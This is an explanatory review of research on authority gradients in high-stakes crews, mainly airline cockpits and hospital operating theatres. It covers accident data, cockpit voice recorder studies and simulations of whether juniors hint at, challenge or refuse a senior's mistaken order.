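# Authority gradients and whether subordinates challenge or refuse in high-stakes crews

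## What is an authority gradient, and what counts as a challenge?

An authority gradient is the difference in rank, experience and standing between the members of a crew. It is steep when the junior defers to the senior, and shallow when the two are close to equals. The idea comes from airline cockpits, where a captain commands a first officer who is also a qualified pilot. Safety researchers now apply it to operating theatres, railways and military units too, because juniors there also sometimes notice a senior's mistake and don't challenge it.

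Writers usually credit the original phrase, "trans-cockpit authority gradient", to Elwyn Edwards, a British specialist in aviation human factors. Some accounts date it to 1975, while *King of the castle* (Luva and Naweed, 2023), a study of power among railway staff, cites a 1988 work second-hand. The 1970s seem likelier because Edwards was already influential then. The Dutch airline KLM turned his 1972 research into human factors training late in that decade, according to *The evolution of Crew Resource Management training in commercial aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999).

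Around 1980 airlines began to train crews in communication, monitoring and shared decision-making, an approach called crew resource management (CRM). Much of the pressure for this training came from the collision of two Boeing 747s on a runway at Tenerife in 1977. Before the collision, a first officer had doubts about the takeoff clearance, and a flight engineer asked a question and then backed down. *The Tenerife moment in health professions' education* (2026) describes the principle behind CRM as the idea that safety is everyone's job, whatever their rank. According to *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*, medicine adopted the term "authority gradient" from aviation through *To Err Is Human*, a report by the US Institute of Medicine.

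### Steep, flat and upside down

A landing at Rome in February 2013 is an example of a steep gradient. The captain had 9,607 hours on that type of aircraft and the first officer had 14. The captain mishandled the landing, the aircraft bounced repeatedly, and the landing gear came off. *Authority Gradients*, an article in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, lists this among many cases that investigators blamed at least partly on the gap between the pilots.

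An authority gradient can form between people even when neither supervises the other. Luva and Naweed interviewed 55 network controllers, the people who authorise trains and repair crews to use the track, at eight railway organisations in Australia and New Zealand. The controllers don't supervise drivers or track workers, yet they have much more authority. The researchers traced this to how the organisations assign blame and how much power and status they give each role. If that is right, a polite and approachable controller can still be at the top of a steep gradient.

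Almost nobody in aviation thinks a crew should have no authority gradient at all. When every decision needs everyone's agreement, decisions are slow, responsibilities become unclear, and people start acting on their own. Cortés (2008), in *CRM Leadership & Followership 2.0*, a course chapter for student pilots, says flat gradients typically arise when two very experienced or two inexperienced pilots fly together. The sign of a flat gradient is a pilot saying "I thought you did that", for example when each assumed the other had checked the weather. This is especially worrying once the aircraft is in the air.

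An authority gradient can also be inverted. The *Human Factors Training Manual* from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, distinguishes authority, which an organisation assigns, from leadership, which a person acquires. If the first officer has the leadership and the captain has only the title, neither pilot is fully in command. Cortés gives the 1990 runway collision of two airliners at Detroit as an example. The usual advice is therefore a moderate gradient, though SKYbrary's article allows for a steeper one in a crisis that needs immediate action.

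### Why juniors defer

Some of it is fear of what the senior can do to them. Aviation Week's *Being a Better Captain, Part 2* points out that strong unions can protect first officers from tyrannical captains, but a bad review from one captain can still reach the chief pilot. In an earlier analysis of the same 55 interviews with railway controllers, Luva and Naweed identified hostility, disparaging language and punitive action among the ways controllers may keep other workers subordinate.

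Another, milder drawback of correcting people is that it insults them. Fischer and Orasanu (1999) gave 157 pilots from three major US airlines eight short descriptions of incidents and asked how they would correct the other pilot's error. They drew on politeness theory, which holds that speakers become more indirect when their words threaten the listener's standing. Pointing out an obvious blunder is a greater threat than pointing out an oversight because it calls the colleague's skill or judgment into question. The theory therefore predicts that pilots will be most indirect about some of the most obvious mistakes.

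These costs matter because otherwise silence would be hard to explain. Noort, Reader and Gillespie, in *Speaking Up to Prevent Harm*, a review of 48 publications, reason that if raising a concern costs little and preventing an accident is worth a lot, a sensible person should raise many false alarms for every correct one. People often stay silent instead. Either speaking costs them more than it seems to from outside, or they aren't sure there is a hazard at all. (False alarms have their own price, too: Cortés warns that captains soon tune out a first officer who cries wolf.)

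That uncertainty is the second reason for deferring, and it is often a good one. The captain usually has more hours and is usually right. A first officer who sees something odd has to judge whether the captain has made a mistake or knows something the first officer doesn't, and the second is usually more likely. But deference doesn't closely match how much the senior deserves it. *Hierarchy in the Cockpit* (Fabre et al., 2022) found that student pilots took more risk when they were deciding alongside a captain. The increase was related to how much authority they saw in him, but not to how trustworthy they thought he was.

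Psychologists describe a similar effect, called status generalisation, in which members of a group treat a difference in status as a sign of general competence, even at things unrelated to the source of the status. *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* (Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues, 1998) tested whether cockpit rank works this way. Student aviators read biographies of two colleagues, identical except that one was labelled "pilot" and the other "copilot". The students rated the pilot higher on competence, intelligence, leadership and verbal ability, and expected him to be the better teacher.

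The students may just have been using the information they had, since pilots in command really are better than copilots on average. That objection works reasonably well for flying but much less well for teaching, which is why the researchers included teaching. A more serious limit is that the students were reading about imaginary people, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but gives little evidence of how strong it is between two professionals who have flown together all week. The effect does fit another observation in the paper, that a first officer who defers to a captain will be quite assertive with someone more junior. If timidity depends on who is listening, timid personalities can't be the main explanation.

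### From a hint to a refusal

"Speaking up" covers very different acts. Suppose a jet is waiting to take off in heavy snow. The captain is the pilot flying, who handles the controls. The first officer is the pilot monitoring, who watches the flight and the captain's actions. A ground crew sprayed the wings with de-icing fluid a good while ago, but the fluid only works for a limited time, and the first officer can see snow sticking.

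1. Hint. The first officer remarks, "It's really coming down out there." The captain agrees that it is.
2. Question. "How long ago did they spray us?" A while, says the captain, but we're next.
3. Stated concern. "I'm worried about the wings. I think that snow is sticking." The captain says it will blow off.
4. Explicit challenge. "Captain, we should not take off like this. We need to go back and get sprayed again." The captain pushes the thrust levers forward.
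5. Taking over. The first officer says "I have control", pulls the levers back and brakes to a stop.
6. Refusal. The captain lines up again and tells the first officer to report them ready. "No. I won't make that call, and I won't fly until someone has cleaned the wings."

Safety voice, the researchers' term for telling others about a perceived hazard, covers the first four rungs. Safety silence is its absence when someone perceives a hazard. A challenge in the strict sense starts only at the fourth rung, with an explicit statement that the action is wrong or should stop. Counting hints will therefore show far more speaking up than counting only challenges. Before the Air Florida crash at Washington National in 1982, the first officer warned the captain repeatedly, in words like "that don't seem right, does it?", but he never got much past the second rung, at least in the remarks that Milanovich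 and colleagues discuss. Airlines and hospitals teach juniors to escalate in steps like these, a method called graded assertiveness.

The top two rungs, refusing and taking over, differ from the rest because the junior no longer has to persuade anyone. Taking over is hard even when the captain cannot object. Fabre (2018), in *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?*, describes a simulator study from the 1970s in which nearly one in four first officers failed to take control from an incapacitated captain. A junior can refuse by not doing their own part, but this stops the aircraft only if that part is necessary. The captain in the snow, for example, could make the radio call himself.

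### Five links

Preventing an accident takes more than a junior's courage to speak up. *The behavioural nature of safety voice* (Noort, 2020) proposes a model in which the junior's concern, the junior's voice and the senior's response all contribute to preventing harm. Noort calls the response safety listening, in which the person addressed may act on the concern, engage with it, ignore it or dismiss it. The concern and the response can each be split in two, which gives five steps. The junior must notice that something is wrong, doubt that the senior has it under control, and speak. The senior must then hear the message, and the action must stop.

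Accidents and near misses show breaks at each point. In September 2019 the crew of a Boeing 737 landed on runway 18L after being cleared for 18R, and investigators judged the first officer's monitoring of the runway alignment inadequate. A crew member who hasn't noticed an error can't object to it. A break at doubt leaves less evidence because it looks like agreement from the outside. In the view of Milanovich and colleagues, belief in a superior's expertise can make juniors discount their own judgment before they form a challenge.

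*Authority gradients between team workers in the rail environment* (Luva and Naweed, 2021) describes two railway cases. In one, at Waterfall in New South Wales, a train entered a 60 km/h curve at 117 km/h, probably after the driver's heart had stopped. The speed alarmed passengers, but the guard did not act, and seven people died. The official inquiry blamed the railway for allowing an authority gradient between drivers and guards that made guards reluctant to step in.

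In the other case, near Gunnedah in the same state, the failure came much later in the chain. The second person in the cab of a freight train warned the driver several times about a stop signal ahead. The driver acknowledged the warnings but passed the signal, and the train ended up 715 metres from another one coming the other way. The junior had noticed, doubted, spoken and got an answer. In the 1978 fuel-exhaustion accident at Portland, Oregon, by contrast, a flight engineer kept raising the fuel state, but the captain's attention was elsewhere and he never properly took in the warnings.

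The chain fails if any link breaks, yet studies usually measure only one. Fischer and Orasanu asked pilots what they would say, which bears on speaking, but a written answer differs from a sentence said aloud to a real captain. The biography experiment bears on doubt. Noort and colleagues complain that much of the literature relies on people's own reports after the event, and that direct observation is scarce. It is scarce partly for ethical reasons, because a researcher who wanted to watch the whole chain, including whether anyone gets hurt, would have to expose someone to a real hazard. Cockpit recordings from accidents come closer to covering the whole chain, since they capture both what the junior said and how the captain responded. In other studies, a finding that juniors spoke up more after some change shows improvement at the third link but leaves the fifth untested.

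### Correcting an error and refusing an order

The first officer in the snow and the captain disagree about whether there is ice on the wings, but both will be on board and neither wants to crash, so the argument would probably end if the captain walked back to a cabin window and saw the ice. They have a shared fate, meaning that the junior, the superior and the people at risk all suffer if nobody corrects the error. *Patient safety in dentistry* notes this as a key difference between aviation and healthcare, since pilots often fall victim to their own decisions and clinicians mostly don't.

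In a different case, the wings are clean, but the flight is carrying a prisoner to a country where he will be tortured. The first officer again says "I won't fly". The captain and the airline already know where the prisoner is going and want the flight to go, and nothing they could observe would settle the matter.

A junior who objects, however forcefully, is correcting an error if the superior would no longer want the action after learning everything the junior knows. Good information may then be enough. If the superior would still want the action, the junior is refusing a wanted order, and information won't help much. CRM developed around the first kind of case. ICAO's manual describes crew coordination as redundancy, with a second person there to catch the first one's errors. The people in charge of a hierarchy have every reason to want errors caught, but much less reason to want subordinates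 to block orders they intend.

Both situations can arise for an approver, the person whose consent a procedure requires before anyone acts on an automated recommendation to use force or apply a sanction. The approver might be a junior intelligence officer who must confirm a building selected by software before aircraft bomb it, or a caseworker who must sign off on a recommendation, based on a risk score, to detain a migrant. Either might think the software has identified the wrong building or person, or might accept the identification but object to the bombing or detention itself.

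## How often do junior pilots challenge the captain, and does it work?

In March 1977 a KLM Boeing 747 stood at the end of a foggy runway on Tenerife. When the captain began to open the throttles, the first officer pointed out that air traffic control hadn't cleared them yet. The captain held the aircraft and told him to ask. The controller gave them a route to fly after takeoff, but not permission to take off. The captain set off anyway, and this time the first officer didn't object. A Pan Am 747 was still on the runway ahead. The flight engineer, who could hear the radio, asked, "Is he not clear then?" *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) quotes a transcript in which the captain first replied, "What do you say?" The engineer repeated the question, the captain answered with an emphatic yes, and seconds later the aircraft collided, killing 583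 people.

The first officer's plain statement worked for about a minute, and the flight engineer's question didn't work. We can't tell from one accident how typical either result is. Researchers have tried to find out mainly by counting who was flying when things went wrong and by reading what crews said.

### Accidents with the captain at the controls

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates U.S. air accidents, reviewed 37 major ones from 1978 to 1990 that it had blamed at least partly on the crew (*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*, 1994). Captains and first officers usually take turns flying, so the captain would be expected to be flying in about half of these accidents, but was flying in 30.

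Some of that could be because captains normally steer on the ground, may choose to do the flying in bad weather, and sometimes take over when a flight goes wrong. The board therefore set aside the 22 accidents in which something like this might have put the captain at the controls. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If the two pilots alternate, captains would be flying in 13 or more of 15 accidents by chance only about once in 270 tries. The board nevertheless declined to draw any conclusion from this.

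The findings on monitoring were more definite. In 31 of the 37 accidents, someone failed to catch or challenge a colleague's error. There were 70 such failures, 54 of them by first officers. The board had already named about three-quarters of the missed or unchallenged errors as causes of the accidents.

Tactical decisions, such as continuing a bad approach, made up 22% of the crews' original errors but 40% of the unchallenged ones. The board's explanation is that a forgotten switch is plainly a mistake and takes a second to point out. When a captain fails to go around (abandon the landing and climb away), there is no new action for the first officer to object to and no obvious moment to speak. The captain may be about to go around anyway, and an objection questions the captain's judgment and perhaps authority.

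Knowing the captain may also matter. In 7 of the 16 accidents with usable records, the two pilots were on their first flight together. For comparison, the board asked four airlines and estimated that only about 3% to 11% of their flights had a newly paired crew. A first officer who has just met the captain can't know how the captain will react to a challenge, although new pairs may also coordinate less well.

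The NTSB couldn't tell whether first officers had missed the captain's errors or had seen them and kept quiet. An authority gradient explains keeping quiet much better than it explains missing the errors. The sample was also selected for crew failure, since the board picked accidents it had already blamed on the crew.

Becker and Ayton (2024), in *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents*, repeated the count on a far larger scale, after decades of CRM. They took 2,293 events from 2000 to 2020 from a worldwide database, all involving larger airliners with two-pilot crews. They excluded taxiing accidents, events involving more than one aircraft, and purely technical failures. They could identify who was flying in 841 events.

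| Type of event | Captain flying | First officer flying | Captain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft lost | 163 | 41 | 79.9% |
| Serious incident | 394 | 184 | 68.2% |
| Incident | 40 | 19 | 67.8% |
| All events | 597 | 244 | 71.0% |

The captain was also flying in 72 of the 90 fatal events. Captains were flying in most events in every region, from 66% at North American airlines to 83% at South American and Caribbean airlines, though the 83% comes from only 42 events.

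All this depends on the two pilots flying equally often, and airlines don't publish a count. Becker and Ayton estimated each pilot's share of the flying from collisions with birds and other animals, which should be equally likely whichever pilot is at the controls. They found 30 collisions with enough detail, and the first officer was flying in 16 and the captain in 14.

That is reassuring but not very precise, because thirty events are compatible with captains flying anywhere from about 28% to 66% of the time. At 66%, most of the gap across all events would disappear, though a good part of the gap among lost aircraft would remain. The check also concerns flights in general. Captains could fly half of all flights and still take more than half of the landings in a storm on a short runway, and a sample of bird strikes wouldn't reveal it. The NTSB's smaller analysis helps here because it excluded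 the bad-weather accidents, and the imbalance remained.

Two other weaknesses matter less than they might. First, Becker and Ayton coded the captain as flying if the captain took over late or if both pilots were on the controls at once. Even if all 107 of these events are counted as the first officer's, the captain was flying in 490 events and the first officer in 351. Second, roles were clear in only 36.6% of the events. Accident reports don't have to mention who was flying, and investigators might mention it more often when it seemed to matter. But for captains and first officers to have been flying equally often across all the events, the captain would have to have been flying in only about 38% of those with unknown roles. That reversal would be strange, though nobody can rule it out.

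The captain's share also rose between 2000 and 2020, which Becker and Ayton take as evidence that CRM and related reforms haven't fixed the problem. But the rate of fatal accidents fell steeply over the decades, to below 0.5 per million flights from 2000 onwards, so flights with the captain at the controls may well have become safer while flights with the first officer at the controls improved faster. Even so, the rising share is hard to reconcile with the idea that CRM has eliminated the authority gradient.

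### Deference or overload?

Factors other than an authority gradient could also produce these numbers. A captain who is flying has to handle the aircraft and command it at the same time, and may do both worse. According to *Role Playing* (Werfelman, 2018), Beveridge and colleagues reviewed 18 earlier studies and concluded that the captain's workload, the first officer's inexperience as a monitor, and the difference in status all contributed.

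The workload explanation has good support. In a NASA simulator experiment that the NTSB cites, captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were flying than when they were monitoring, which can be explained without assuming that first officers were timid. But if workload explained the whole imbalance, we would expect the captain's share to be clearly higher in emergencies, when there is most to do. Becker and Ayton found that it was 76.3% in events with a technical failure or emergency and 69.6% in the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Most of the imbalance was present even on flights where the aircraft was working normally.

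In a simulator study that Becker and Ayton summarise, Behrend and Dehais gave 62 commercial pilots an approach with a tailwind that should have made them go around. Captains and first officers made similar choices when they were flying, but when they were monitoring, captains called off the landing significantly more often. The monitoring pilots had the same job and differed in rank, so an overloaded captain can't explain the difference. Experience might, because captains have more of it.

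Status and experience are hard to separate because airline pilots tend to gain them together. However, a 1998 study in the review that Werfelman describes points to status. It found that monitoring pilots were more assertive about an outside threat than about a possible error by the pilot flying. Reluctance to correct a colleague would produce that difference, but inexperience alone wouldn't obviously do so.

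Becker and Ayton's data on teamwork provide only limited evidence that deference drives the pattern. If it did, poor teamwork should be more common when the captain is flying. They found no such link across all events, but they did find one among lost aircraft. The captain was flying in 82% of those accidents with poor teamwork and 57% of the others, though there were only 21 others. Becker, an airline pilot, also judged teamwork himself where the reports didn't settle it (an independent expert agreed with him on 30 of 32 test cases).

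The imbalance is probably real and probably has more than one cause. It's reasonable evidence that first officers check captains less effectively than captains check first officers, but weak evidence that first officers see errors and are afraid to mention them.

### What crews said before they crashed

Cockpit voice recorders allow a more direct test. For *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) collected transcripts of 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Research assistants read 14,128 turns of conversation by captains, first officers and flight engineers and marked each one in which the speaker raised a hazard. They then coded what happened in the next three turns.

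Crews spoke up in all but two of the accidents, and one of those two was Air India 182, which a bomb destroyed in flight. On average, about 14% of the speaking turns in a transcript raised a hazard. The researchers concluded that silence can't be assumed to be the cause of accidents, and that speaking up isn't enough to prevent them.

Many of the warnings came too late or concerned a problem nobody could fix. On one US Air Force flight, the co-pilot remarked on all the birds and the captain agreed, but the aircraft hit them before the crew could react. On a Scandinavian Airlines flight, the first officer reported engine trouble several times and the crew understood him, but ice had already gone into the engines.

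In other cases the captain didn't act on the co-pilot's concern in time. Before TWA 514 hit a mountain in 1974, the first officer complained, "I hate the altitude jumping around", but the captain kept looking for the ground. On an Aeroflot flight, the co-pilot proposed going around. The captain asked why, and by the time he agreed, it was too late.

Outright dismissal was less common than these examples might suggest. Noort and colleagues scored each response −1 for disagreement, 0 for no response, 1 for verbal agreement and 2 for immediate action. The average was 0.89. In 82 accidents every response was favourable, while in 33 the crew repeatedly ignored or rejected warnings. Juniors spoke up less where listening was poor, perhaps because being dismissed discourages the next attempt, but listening accounted for only about 4.5% of the variation. The paper also reports that juniors were listened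 to less well than captains. That may be true, but the printed test statistic is far too small for the significance level beside it, so I don't rely on this result.

Who raised hazards varied with national culture. The researchers gave each airline its country of registration's score for "power distance", the extent to which people accept unequal power. For a 50-point increase in the score, about half the scale, the odds that a junior's speaking turn raised a hazard fell by about a third. Captains raised hazards more often at high-scoring airlines. They weren't noticeably worse at listening to juniors there, so the problem seems to be that juniors stay silent. A country's score is a crude measure of how two particular pilots see each other, especially at airlines that hire from all over the world.

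Crews in accidents since CRM raised hazards in a smaller share of their turns than crews before about 1981, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. They suggest that captains now respond to the first warning, so nobody has to repeat it, or that speaking up now prevents accidents that would once have entered the sample. Longer recordings may also explain the drop. Pandolfo and colleagues note that older recorders kept 30 minutes of sound and modern ones keep 120, and a longer transcript may contain more routine talk, which would lower the share of turns that raise hazards.

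Listening appears to have improved over the same period. The paper's overall test of this has the same problem of mismatched statistics, but a separate analysis found improvement at airlines from low-power-distance countries, and its statistics are consistent with each other. Much else about flying changed after 1981, so controlled trials are needed to tell whether the training itself changed behaviour.

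### Why a sample of crashes can't give a success rate

The 170 accidents with warnings don't show how often warnings work, because a warning that prevents an accident leaves no transcript in the collection. The recordings would look the same whether someone spoke up in 17,000 dangerous moments and it worked 99% of the time, or someone spoke up in only 170 and it never worked.

To tell these apart, researchers would need recordings from flights that got into trouble but landed safely. Airlines tightly restrict access to such recordings, and Noort and colleagues had none.

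Pandolfo and colleagues compared 45 incidents, a third of them fatal, a third with damage but no deaths, and a third with neither. They sorted the responses to safety concerns into six kinds. In four of them, the listener engages with what the speaker said by acting on the concern, declining it for a reason, asking about it, or adding information to help work out what is going on. The other two are dismissing the concern, which includes ignoring it, and "token listening", in which the listener agrees and then carries on as before. In one collision, a crew told to descend confirmed that they were descending and then reported that they were still 500 feet too high.

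Engaging with what a speaker says doesn't always mean obeying it. When a controller offered US Airways 1549 a runway after birds had disabled both its engines, the captain declined and landed in the Hudson River. In 2001 a controller mixed up two flights, and a Japan Air Lines crew followed the controller's instruction even though their collision-warning system was signaling them to climb. They nearly hit another aircraft. The researchers think a good response works by giving everyone the same correct understanding of the danger, which sometimes means telling the speaker that they're wrong.

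In one of their cases, from 1999, a United crew got lost while taxiing in thick fog and told the controller that they might be on a runway. She told them to stand by and stop talking, and cleared a US Airways flight to take off. The US Airways crew had heard the exchange and refused to take off until someone worked out where the United aircraft was. The controller then questioned the United crew properly and found them. The refusal worked partly because only the US Airways crew could fly their aircraft, and partly because the controller wanted to avoid a collision as much as the pilots did.

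These comparisons suggest how a warning prevents harm, but they don't show how often warnings succeed. The researchers chose only incidents in which someone spoke up. The third of incidents without deaths or damage came from air traffic control radio, which doesn't pick up private talk between a captain and a first officer. In the doctoral thesis *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) extended the work to 412 incidents and found that better listening restored the crew's grasp of the situation, which was associated with less severe outcomes. That's encouraging, but crews also find it easier to listen well when the problem is mild and they have plenty of time, which may explain some of the association.

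### Silence and softened speech

Ask pilots directly and many admit to keeping quiet. In a survey of 249 British airline pilots, cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, nearly 40% of first officers said they had failed to pass on a safety concern to the captain more than once. They wanted to avoid conflict, or deferred to the captain's experience and authority. (The Foundation's article dates the survey to 1992, but the paper it cites is from 1983, so these pilots had probably had little CRM training.)

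Later surveys don't suggest that the problem went away. In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 cockpit and cabin crew, who reported staying silent on half of the occasions when they had something to speak up about. Silence was most common among first officers and pursers (who lead the cabin crew). The main reasons were fear of damaging a relationship, fear of punishment, and pressure to keep the operation moving. In *The Persistence of Safety Silence*, Perkins (2022) surveyed 822 airline pilots, and two-thirds said that as first officers they hesitated between one and ten times a year to raise a safety concern. These figures don't form a trend, because one measures silence and the other hesitation, and people's memory of both is unreliable.

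Junior pilots can speak up in many ways that are softer than a challenge. Fischer and Orasanu's work on how pilots correct each other covers this softened speech. *PS in Aviation (Special Edition)*, a review of cockpit communication research, reports that the difference in power affected how people spoke up more than gender or culture did.

A cargo flight that crashed at Lubbock, Texas, in 2009 shows what softening can cost. The first officer was flying an approach in icing conditions when the flaps failed to extend properly. Both pilots had learned to go around in that situation. The captain started trying to fix the flaps instead, and as the stall warnings went off, she asked him whether she should go around. He said no. She later told investigators that asking was her way of saying she wanted to go around "without stepping on toes". She also assumed he had a good reason, since he had nearly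 14,000 flying hours to her 2,100 and colleagues called him a "guru". After he took the controls she was still worried but said nothing more, and couldn't explain why. Both of them survived. (It was also a case in which the first officer began as pilot flying, so giving the captain the monitoring job doesn't remove the gradient.)

The captain's presence can also change what a junior pilot thinks is dangerous. In the *Hierarchy in the Cockpit* experiment, 17 student pilots judged 50 landing scenarios, first alone and then paired with an Airbus A380 captain whom the researchers had told to choose to land in all but the most extreme scenarios. In moderately risky scenarios, the students became more willing to land as soon as they were paired with him, before they knew his choice. In highly risky ones, their willingness rose again after they heard that he would land. They also took longer to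 decide against him than to agree with him.

The first of those effects can't be obedience, because the students had nothing to obey yet. The researchers think they wanted to look competent. The experiment used 17 young men and one very senior captain, so it probably shows something near the upper limit of the effect. But it suggests why the NTSB had such trouble separating errors that first officers missed from errors they kept quiet about. A first officer whose sense of risk has already shifted towards the captain's sees fewer problems to raise.

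### Silent half the time, yet heard in nearly every crash

The surveys and the recordings seem to contradict each other because they count different things. Bienefeld and Grote counted occasions on which someone had a concern, while Noort and colleagues counted accidents in which anyone raised at least one. If a crew has seven separate concerns before a crash, and each independently has a one-half chance of going unmentioned, the chance that they mention at least one is over 99%. Real concerns aren't independent, but a crew can still stay silent about half of them and be counted as having spoken up.

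Noort and colleagues consider their result much higher than the 44% of concerns that people voiced in earlier research. Their figure is a share of accidents and the earlier one is a share of concerns, so we can't conclude from the comparison that pilots facing death speak up more than other people, though they may.

The finding that crews spoke up in 170 accidents is easy to misread as a finding about juniors, but it counts anyone in the crew, including the captain. It includes both a captain who says that the engines are failing and a first officer who only hints at a problem. By this measure, Lubbock would count as an accident with safety voice, and Tenerife, where the last warning was a question, also counts.

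The two kinds of evidence also cover different moments. A survey respondent may be remembering a slightly fast approach that ended in a normal landing, when staying quiet had no consequences. The recordings run to the end, by which time the danger is often obvious to everyone aboard. A first officer who stays silent while there is time to go around can still shout once it is too late, and would then appear in both sets of results.

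Neither set contains a count of explicit challenges. Noort and colleagues didn't grade how assertive each warning was, and suggest this as a subject for later research. The recordings therefore show that complete silence is rare before a crash, but not that juniors often go beyond hints, questions and stated concerns. The 54 monitoring failures by first officers that the NTSB identified suggest that they often don't, particularly over the captain's decisions.

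## Do junior doctors and nurses stop a senior's mistake?

On 29 March 2005 Elaine Bromiley, a 37-year-old mother of two, went into a British clinic for a routine sinus operation. Soon after she was anaesthetised, her airway collapsed. The consultant anaesthetist couldn't get a tube into her windpipe and could barely get air into her lungs without one. He called for help, and a second senior anaesthetist and an ear, nose and throat surgeon joined him. This recognised emergency is called "can't intubate, can't ventilate". Under the guidelines, doctors should stop trying to insert the tube and get oxygen in some other way, if necessary by cutting into the windpipe through the neck.

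The three doctors kept trying to insert the breathing tube. Harmer (2005), in *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley*, found that the patient's blood oxygen stayed at or below 40% for about 20 minutes (a healthy person's is above about 95%). She never regained consciousness and died 13 days later.

The nurses could see that the patient was blue and convulsing. Leslie (2014) writes in *How mistakes can save lives* that one nurse found a set of instruments for opening the windpipe and presented it to the doctors, who didn't acknowledge her. Another phoned the intensive care unit to have a bed prepared. When she told the doctors, they looked at her, she said later, as if she were overreacting. *Lessons from the Bromiley Case*, an article on the medical education site LITFL, recounts that she then cancelled the bed.

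When Harmer interviewed the theatre staff, they all seemed surprised that nobody had opened the windpipe. By then they knew how the operation had ended, and hindsight may have sharpened their memory of what they thought at the time. But they fetched the instruments and booked the bed before anyone knew the outcome, so at least two nurses had noticed the danger and doubted that the doctors had it under control. (Those two details come from a timeline by her husband, Martin Bromiley, who drew on evidence from the inquest. Harmer's own report doesn't include them.)

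The nurses didn't tell the doctors to stop. Telling a surgeon that the instruments are ready is only a hint, the mildest form of challenge. It's easy to miss if you are bent over a patient's throat and have lost track of time, as these doctors had. The first anaesthetist told Harmer that he had no idea how long it had been. Leslie suggests that each doctor also took some reassurance from watching the others fail at the same thing. A nurse who said "You have to cut into her neck now" might have got through to them, but Harmer couldn't be certain that the cut would have saved the patient.

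Harmer recommended that any member of theatre staff should feel comfortable suggesting treatment, and that in any emergency one person should keep the record and call out how much time has passed. The second recommendation may be more useful, because a nurse whose job is to call out the time can do so without contradicting anybody.

Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot, recognised in Harmer's report the sort of accident his own industry studies. The comparison is good up to a point, but the theatre staff, though they all wanted the patient to live, weren't at risk themselves as a cockpit crew would be. If fear for their own lives is part of what makes junior pilots speak, theatre staff should be less likely to speak up. A nurse also has fewer options than a first officer, who can take the controls. She can't very well push a surgeon aside and open the windpipe herself.

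### An order to give blood

One accident can't show how typical those nurses were, so researchers have staged a senior's mistake in a simulated operating theatre and watched what the junior did.

*Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould, Naik and colleagues, 2013) reports a simulation with 49 anaesthesia residents, doctors in specialist training, at two universities in Ontario. The simulated patient was a Jehovah's Witness who had explicitly refused blood and was now bleeding dangerously. An actor played the attending, the senior anaesthetist in charge, and told the resident to transfuse the patient anyway. The residents believed that the study was about teamwork and that the attending was a new recruit they would soon be working with, so they had reason to protect the relationship.

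The researchers randomly assigned each resident to a team whose actors behaved either hierarchically or not. Most residents in both groups checked the blood and gave it. The typical score for how strongly residents challenged the order was no higher in the non-hierarchical teams. The residents' own seniority made more difference, as final-year residents tended to challenge effectively, whereas second-years typically asked one question or stated one concern and then dropped it.

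Two doctors wrote to the journal to point out that the attending's order wasn't a simple slip. Dolenska (2013), in *Consent in Jehovah's Witnesses*, noted that under UK law a refusal of life-saving treatment binds doctors only if it meets strict conditions, including a signed and witnessed document. Without such a document, the doctor must act in the patient's best interests, and the transfusion might be lawful. Nethercott's letter argued that the order wasn't clearly unethical either. Nethercott had worked on a case in which a Jehovah's Witness bled to death after childbirth, and the staff had argued about giving blood both during the emergency and long afterwards.

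These objections make the compliance rate harder to interpret. Some residents may have obeyed because they thought saving the patient's life was right, or weren't sure it was wrong. The same ambiguity makes the experiment more relevant to refusal than most medical simulations. Reminding the attending of the patient's wishes would settle the matter only if the attending had forgotten them. If the attending knew and wanted the transfusion anyway, the resident had to decide whether to carry out the order.

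In interviews afterwards, though, residents mostly explained their behavior in terms of hierarchy. They described avoiding conflict, adapting to whichever attending they were with, and phrasing objections as questions so they wouldn't sound like challenges. One had arrived early on the first day of residency and drawn up the drugs for the first patient. The attending threw them in the garbage and didn't speak to the resident until after lunch. At one of the universities, residents kept a secret book on how to behave with each attending.

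Others thought the decision wasn't theirs. One resident had pierced the bag of blood and hung it on the drip, but thought he hadn't really given blood because someone else had made the decision. Another compared a resident to a guest in the attending's operating room. A third cared most that no regulator could hold him ultimately responsible, since he had followed the attending's directions.

The interviewers had asked about hierarchy, and the interviews followed a debriefing in which the researchers revealed the deception and taught the residents how to challenge a senior. Residents who had just learned that they failed a test of standing up to authority had a reason to blame authority. Still, the remark "I hadn't really given the blood" suggests that the speaker didn't believe giving it was right.

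Several residents saw value in deference, saying that a crisis needs someone in charge and that attendings know the most. They have a point. Seniors are usually competent, so staying quiet does no harm on most days, which helps explain why the habit persists. The researchers found no case, in the interviews or in earlier literature, of a strong challenge that had ended badly. That should reassure nervous residents only a little, because strong challenges were rare and people probably make them when they are surest they are right.

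### Does it help if the senior is nice?

If juniors are quiet because seniors are frightening, then less frightening seniors ought to help. Two experiments tested this and seem to disagree.

In *Power and conflict* (2015), Friedman, Hayter, Everett and their colleagues put anaesthesia trainees in a simulated airway emergency similar to Bromiley's. An actor playing the consultant made clearly wrong decisions, which gave each trainee four chances to object. Some trainees had a strict consultant who shut them out, and others had an open one who included them. The two groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they challenged the consultant.

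Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*, found that the surgeon's behavior had a very large effect on whether trainees spoke up. They taught 55 medical students to use a surgical simulator, where the rule was to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon encouraged some students with lines such as "Your opinion is important," and told others things like "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later the surgeon told the student to cut without burning. Students counted as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut.

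| | Friedman and colleagues | Barzallo Salazar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 34 anaesthesia trainees | 55 medical students |
| Situation | Airway emergency | Planned operation |
| What the senior varied | Strict or open manner | Explicit encouragement or discouragement |
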